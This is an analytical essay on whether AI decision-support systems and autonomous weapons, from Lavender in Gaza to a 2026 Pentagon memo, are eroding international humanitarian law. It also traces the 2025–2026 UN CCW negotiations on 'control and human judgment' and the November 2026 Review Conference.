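The most troubling recent evidence comes from the war in Gaza, but it concerns decision support rather than autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that a machine identified its targets. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

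If the officers were right, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target had been reduced to a quick look. Critics of autonomous weapons fear this kind of looser reading of the law, and here it happened with a human approving each strike. However, the same officers said that commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People set that limit, and an army using paper files could adopt the same one. Lavender may have changed the scale, because a permissive policy does far more damage when it is applied to a list of tens of thousands of names. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have covered neither the software nor the policy.

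The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, also involved decision support. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which incorporated the language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, and some critics blamed over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian deaths. Nobody can tell how many of those deaths to attribute to the software, because there is no comparison with strikes planned without it.

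Human Rights Watch warns that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downward" when armies accept less human judgment and treat a computer's probabilities as legal assessments. It identifies a plausible way this could happen. The law requires only feasible precautions, and less is feasible in a hurry, so an army that buys software to attack faster could cite lack of time as its reason for checking less. Human Rights Watch answers that an army may not use time pressure it created itself as an excuse. If states accept the excuse anyway, they will weaken the duty without changing its wording. Human Rights Watch made this argument about decision support and expressly left autonomous weapons out of the briefing. The reasoning would also apply to autonomous weapons, but the evidence from Gaza and Iran does not show that they have had this effect.

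Human Rights Watch lists the Ukrainian drone Saker Scout among weapons that use AI to select and engage targets. Its makers told New Scientist in 2023 that it had struck targets with no human involved, on a small scale, and could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. This confirms that autonomous weapons have spread beyond ships and fixed defences, but not that the rules have weakened, because an attack on a tank at the front, with no civilians nearby, may satisfy even the ICRC's reading of the law. Better evidence of erosion would be armies shifting their use of these weapons from military vehicles to people, or from front lines without civilians to towns, and defending the change as lawful.

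### The Pentagon's January memo

American policy on autonomous weapons has been changing too. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates the Pentagon's strategy memo for adopting AI at "wartime speed" to 9 January 2026. The memo put the department's chief AI office in charge of "eliminating blockers", meaning policies and other barriers to fielding AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

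Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" a requirement that autonomous weapons leave room for their operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. This requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, reissued in January 2023. But Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy "does not explicitly rescind" the Pentagon's preference for human control, and warned of confusion.

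Later events favour Defense One's reading. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says a presidential order of 5 June called for an updated directive on autonomy in weapons. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty update and treated Directive 3000.09 as current policy, so the directive still applied in June, five months after the memo. The revision is the more serious threat to the requirement. Gallego worried that it might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use judgment, while the White House said the order would keep AI systems controllable and lines of accountability clear.

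Even repealing the directive would change American policy, not the law of war. The memo's contract terms may matter more. Defense One reported that the Pentagon must write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not hold it to a stricter standard than the law. Human Rights Watch recounts that when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth directed the department to label it a "supply chain risk". If suppliers' limits and the department's internal rules were both removed, the limits on autonomous weapons would depend on how strictly the government's lawyers read the law.

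### Can practice weaken a rule that states still profess?

International lawyers can reply to much of this evidence by citing *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The International Court of Justice held that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by pleading an exception within the rule, it confirms the rule. Courts should generally treat inconsistent conduct as a breach, not as the beginning of a new rule. Israel and the United States both say they follow distinction and proportionality, and neither claims a right to attack civilians. By the court's reasoning, even serious violations in Gaza or Iran would leave those rules in force.

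The reply is convincing about the law's legal force, but it doesn't address the risk that states will interpret the law more loosely. A government that says it took every feasible precaution confirms that the duty exists, but may also lower the standard for what counts as feasible. Other governments can object only if they know what happened. They can see a bombed apartment block, but usually not the error rate an army accepted or how many seconds an officer spent reviewing a name on a target list. This secrecy makes silent acceptance more likely, though silence is poor evidence of agreement when states don't know what happened.

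Customary rules are also hard to erode, because they change only when states widely follow a new practice and believe that the law allows or requires it. Bode and Huelss concede that American drone strikes met neither condition, and that new custom is even less likely when few states have advanced autonomous weapons. Treaties are hard to change through practice alone too, because later practice settles their meaning only if it shows that the parties agree. The erosion argument therefore gives little reason to expect that distinction or proportionality will stop being law. It is more convincing as a warning that what commanders must do to comply with those rules could change. Military manuals, legal reviews and court judgments would show whether this has happened, but the argument's supporters have so far relied much more on how armies operate than on such documents.

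The treaty campaigners want could also weaken the law, because if the major military powers ignored it, governments might conclude that the laws of war are optional. The submarine rule and the treaty banning anti-personnel mines both give this worry some support. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. But a state does not break a treaty it never joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and legal trade in the mines still nearly stopped. The damage would be greater if powerful states signed the new treaty and then cheated, or if governments began to argue that whatever it did not ban was allowed. Negotiators can guard against that argument with a clause stating that existing law continues to apply in full. They have no comparable protection against cheating, which depends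 on how much military advantage the parties must give up.

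## What have governments accepted and refused in the UN talks?

Governments have accepted a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a general need for "control and human judgment", and the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. They have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

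The parties began with informal meetings in 2014. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS), which first met in 2017. In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or only guidance. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered states' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it until the Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

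States can also use the veto on procedure. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and blocking observers from taking part. States can also gain by objecting late, because decisions need consensus. At a September planning meeting, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). But because the report also needed consensus, its adoption means that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all let it through.

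### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the Protocol's rule on weapons reviews, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The United States preferred the wording of its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording in the adopted report is "control and human judgment".

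Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition over a road for two hours to hunt enemy trucks. Under the campaigners' standard, the commander must be able to predict what the weapon will do on that road and to limit where and how long it operates. The American phrase sets no fixed level of human judgment, so it could allow the commander to exercise all of that judgment before launch if the weapon and the setting justified it.

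The December draft was more specific. A person would assess the legal obligations, and the commander would restrict the types of target, the time, the area and the number of strikes. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, and it would have to disable itself unless someone could switch it off in time. Under the September report, a human is still expected to judge whether the attack is lawful, but control can be direct or indirect, and the report contains fewer of these safeguards.

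The change in word order caused one of the sharpest arguments of the final week. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested that someone must supervise the weapon throughout. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" before it could mean a machine controlling itself. That reading was plausible, since Finland told the same meeting that "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system" could abort an attack after human operators no longer could, and Britain called human mechanisms only one facet of control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Belgium pointed out that even "human judgment and control" had been a concession by states that wanted meaningful human control.

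The underlying disagreement was about whether a good prediction before launch is enough human control. The chair's draft of 1 September let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan objected that a state could meet this standard with a good-faith prediction even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore answered that air defence crews have only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. Norway supported Ireland's approach and said it did not require constant supervision, only that someone be able to act on a fresh judgment whenever the law requires one.

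Singapore's objection is convincing for a gun that intercepts missiles, but weaker for a munition that circles for two hours, because a person has time to think and the main obstacle is keeping a radio link open. The adopted wording did not end the disagreement. Norway said afterwards that states still had to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie".

### What changed between December and September

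States made more progress on the definition. The United States had long considered a definition unnecessary because IHL covers every weapon, but in 2024 it acknowledged that states were picturing different weapons and therefore different outcomes. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a provisional definition from November 2024 covering systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention. The December 2025 draft covered only systems that can do all three.

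In the final week, delegates argued over when a human counts as having already chosen the target, which would exclude a weapon from the definition. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 1 September, Norway wanted the exclusion to apply only if the person had also settled the circumstances of the attack. Israel said the deciding factor was who chose the target. China warned against making the moment of engagement a condition, because armies have used target-triggered weapons since the First World War, and their users never know that moment in advance.

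Hours before the Group adopted the report, in den Bosch put its understanding of the definition on record, according to the United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon falls within it if the commander names only a class of objects, such as tanks, and leaves the weapon to find them, because the commander has not chosen the target in the way that picking out a particular enemy formation would. Without this distinction, a state could claim that choosing a target profile amounts to choosing a target.

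The rest of the report is less substantive than the December draft, judging by what the chair and delegations said at the planning meeting and in the Group's final sessions.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Unpredictable weapons | No use if the effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited | No such ban, but people must be able to understand the anticipated effects |
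| Weapons that change their own mission | No significant change without human intervention | No such limit |
| Modified weapons | Review of changes that significantly affect targeting or effects | No such review |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | The chair deleted this on 3 September |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban |

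The most serious loss is the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, because Brazil and the ICRC regard that ban as existing law. Brazil also regretted losing references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said every earlier version had contained. The December draft does not use those words, although Ireland recalled that the chair's version of 5 June did.

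The United States called the limit on weapons changing their own mission problematic in practice and in law. Israel argued that a system might lawfully update itself within limits set beforehand, and proposed forbidding only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL". Allowing such updates makes sense for a drone that reroutes around bad weather, but a rule against unlawful changes adds nothing to the law, and an engineer could not use it to determine whether a weapon may switch from attacking trucks to attacking buses. Belgium worried instead that the draft was too permissive, because an employee of the manufacturer could approve a new mission.

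The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, as an earlier version of the rolling text had done. The December draft said "military objects", and by 1 September the relevant paragraph mentioned only "types of targets" and no longer limited the number of strikes. Norway asked to restore the strike limit as a simple way to make a weapon stop until someone authorised it to continue. The ICRC still sought a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in a working paper for the final session.

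### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the planning meeting that it did not see "any convincing arguments" for new limits or bans. It agreed that human control matters, but said each state should decide what form it takes. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. But states that accept the same law read it differently, so repeating that it applies does not settle which reading a commander should follow. Israel said IHL does not require a human determination for each use of a weapon. Norway said the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Protocol I requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

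The United States wants to clarify existing law before anyone adds to it. It proposed several more years of talks, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the rules. It also went further than Israel, saying that attacks with these weapons always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects and measures to limit civilian harm. It would require people to monitor a weapon or cancel an attack only where feasible. The United States therefore accepts that general rules need explaining, but it would leave that task to states that may never agree.

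China supports human control in principle but resists several of the measures that would put it into practice. It called human control the core of the text and supported going back to "human judgment and control". But it objected to listing limits on scale, duration and area, and to the rule on changes of mission.

India warned against stigmatizing new technology or impeding legitimate research. That would be a fair objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but neither the ICRC nor the campaigners want one. Singapore made a stronger case for waiting, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons refused to join. The landmine treaty curbed the trade in mines even though the largest military powers did not join, but armies had less to lose by giving up mines than they would by giving up autonomous drones.

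Austria argued that without common rules, states would adopt a "myriad" of national interpretations and undermine the law. The ICRC called the report a "missed opportunity" because it recalls general principles but gives developers and soldiers little operational guidance. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama proposed limiting the talks to five days if they merely continued as before.

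Austria also said that more discussion would not resolve any of the outstanding issues, and that only a negotiating mandate could. This is less persuasive, because negotiators working by consensus would face the same objections from the same governments. A mandate would give them a clearer goal and a deadline, but any government could still block an agreement.

### Does restating the law protect it?

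A report that repeats existing law can still be useful. It records rival governments' agreement that people remain accountable and that these weapons need human judgment, so a government that later denied either point would contradict a report it had accepted. Smaller states can also cite the report when they question a weapon's use.

On the day of adoption, Türkiye said that the elements created no new obligations and that the references to control set no new standard. It takes "must" in the text to mean only the obligations each state already has. It added that accepting this language did not amount to recognising "settled rules of customary international law". A lawyer would therefore struggle to use the report as evidence that all states consider themselves bound by its wording.

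Restating existing duties could also weaken them, as in den Bosch recognised when he deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained, in the United Nations transcript for 3 September, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might water down existing duties. The same concern applies to unpredictable weapons. Protocol I still forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, and a non-binding report cannot repeal it. Panama stated for the record that nobody may read the report as inconsistent with such prohibitions.

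The September report has probably not weakened the law. Its supporters obtained a shared definition and a few principles, and France, Norway and Switzerland all said that the missing elements should return in later work. Any damage is to expectations, because the next drafters will start from this report, and anyone who wants the December safeguards back will have to win support for them again.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

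The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

Russia would not accept a mandate to "negotiate". After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might have no legal force. The Group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

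The Group now has to produce an instrument, where before it had to produce only elements of one. But Russia kept the chance to object twice, first to the instrument's content and then to its legal force. The CCW can still produce binding law, as it did in 2003, when its parties agreed a protocol on explosive remnants of war after giving negotiators a mandate to draft it.

Supporters of a treaty cite several counts of states, which measure different things. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the total, and being ready to negotiate does not commit a state to a binding result. Halfway through the Review Conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count measures support for a binding result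 rather than readiness to negotiate on a particular text, so the two figures do not show a trend. Neither count shows how many states would accept a particular ban, or sign a treaty that Russia and the United States stayed out of.

### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW offers a partial way around the veto, and Panama has asked states to explore it. A majority of the parties can require the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on a new protocol. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 states as ready to negotiate, although some of them might not support this route. The conference would have to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the CCW itself, by consensus, so an opponent could still try to block it.

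The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so it can adopt a treaty that a few states oppose. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it days later. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with Russia among those against. The vote showed wide support for talks but did not commit any state to a treaty.

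Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as others did for the 1997 landmine and 2008 cluster munition treaties. They could move faster and write stricter rules, but probably without Russia and the United States. Some supporters of negotiations dislike the idea. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks outside the CCW, and Brazil said the CCW offered the best path, though not indefinitely. The Group is now drafting until 2028, so advocates of a separate treaty would have to persuade such governments to leave the CCW talks before knowing whether those talks have failed.
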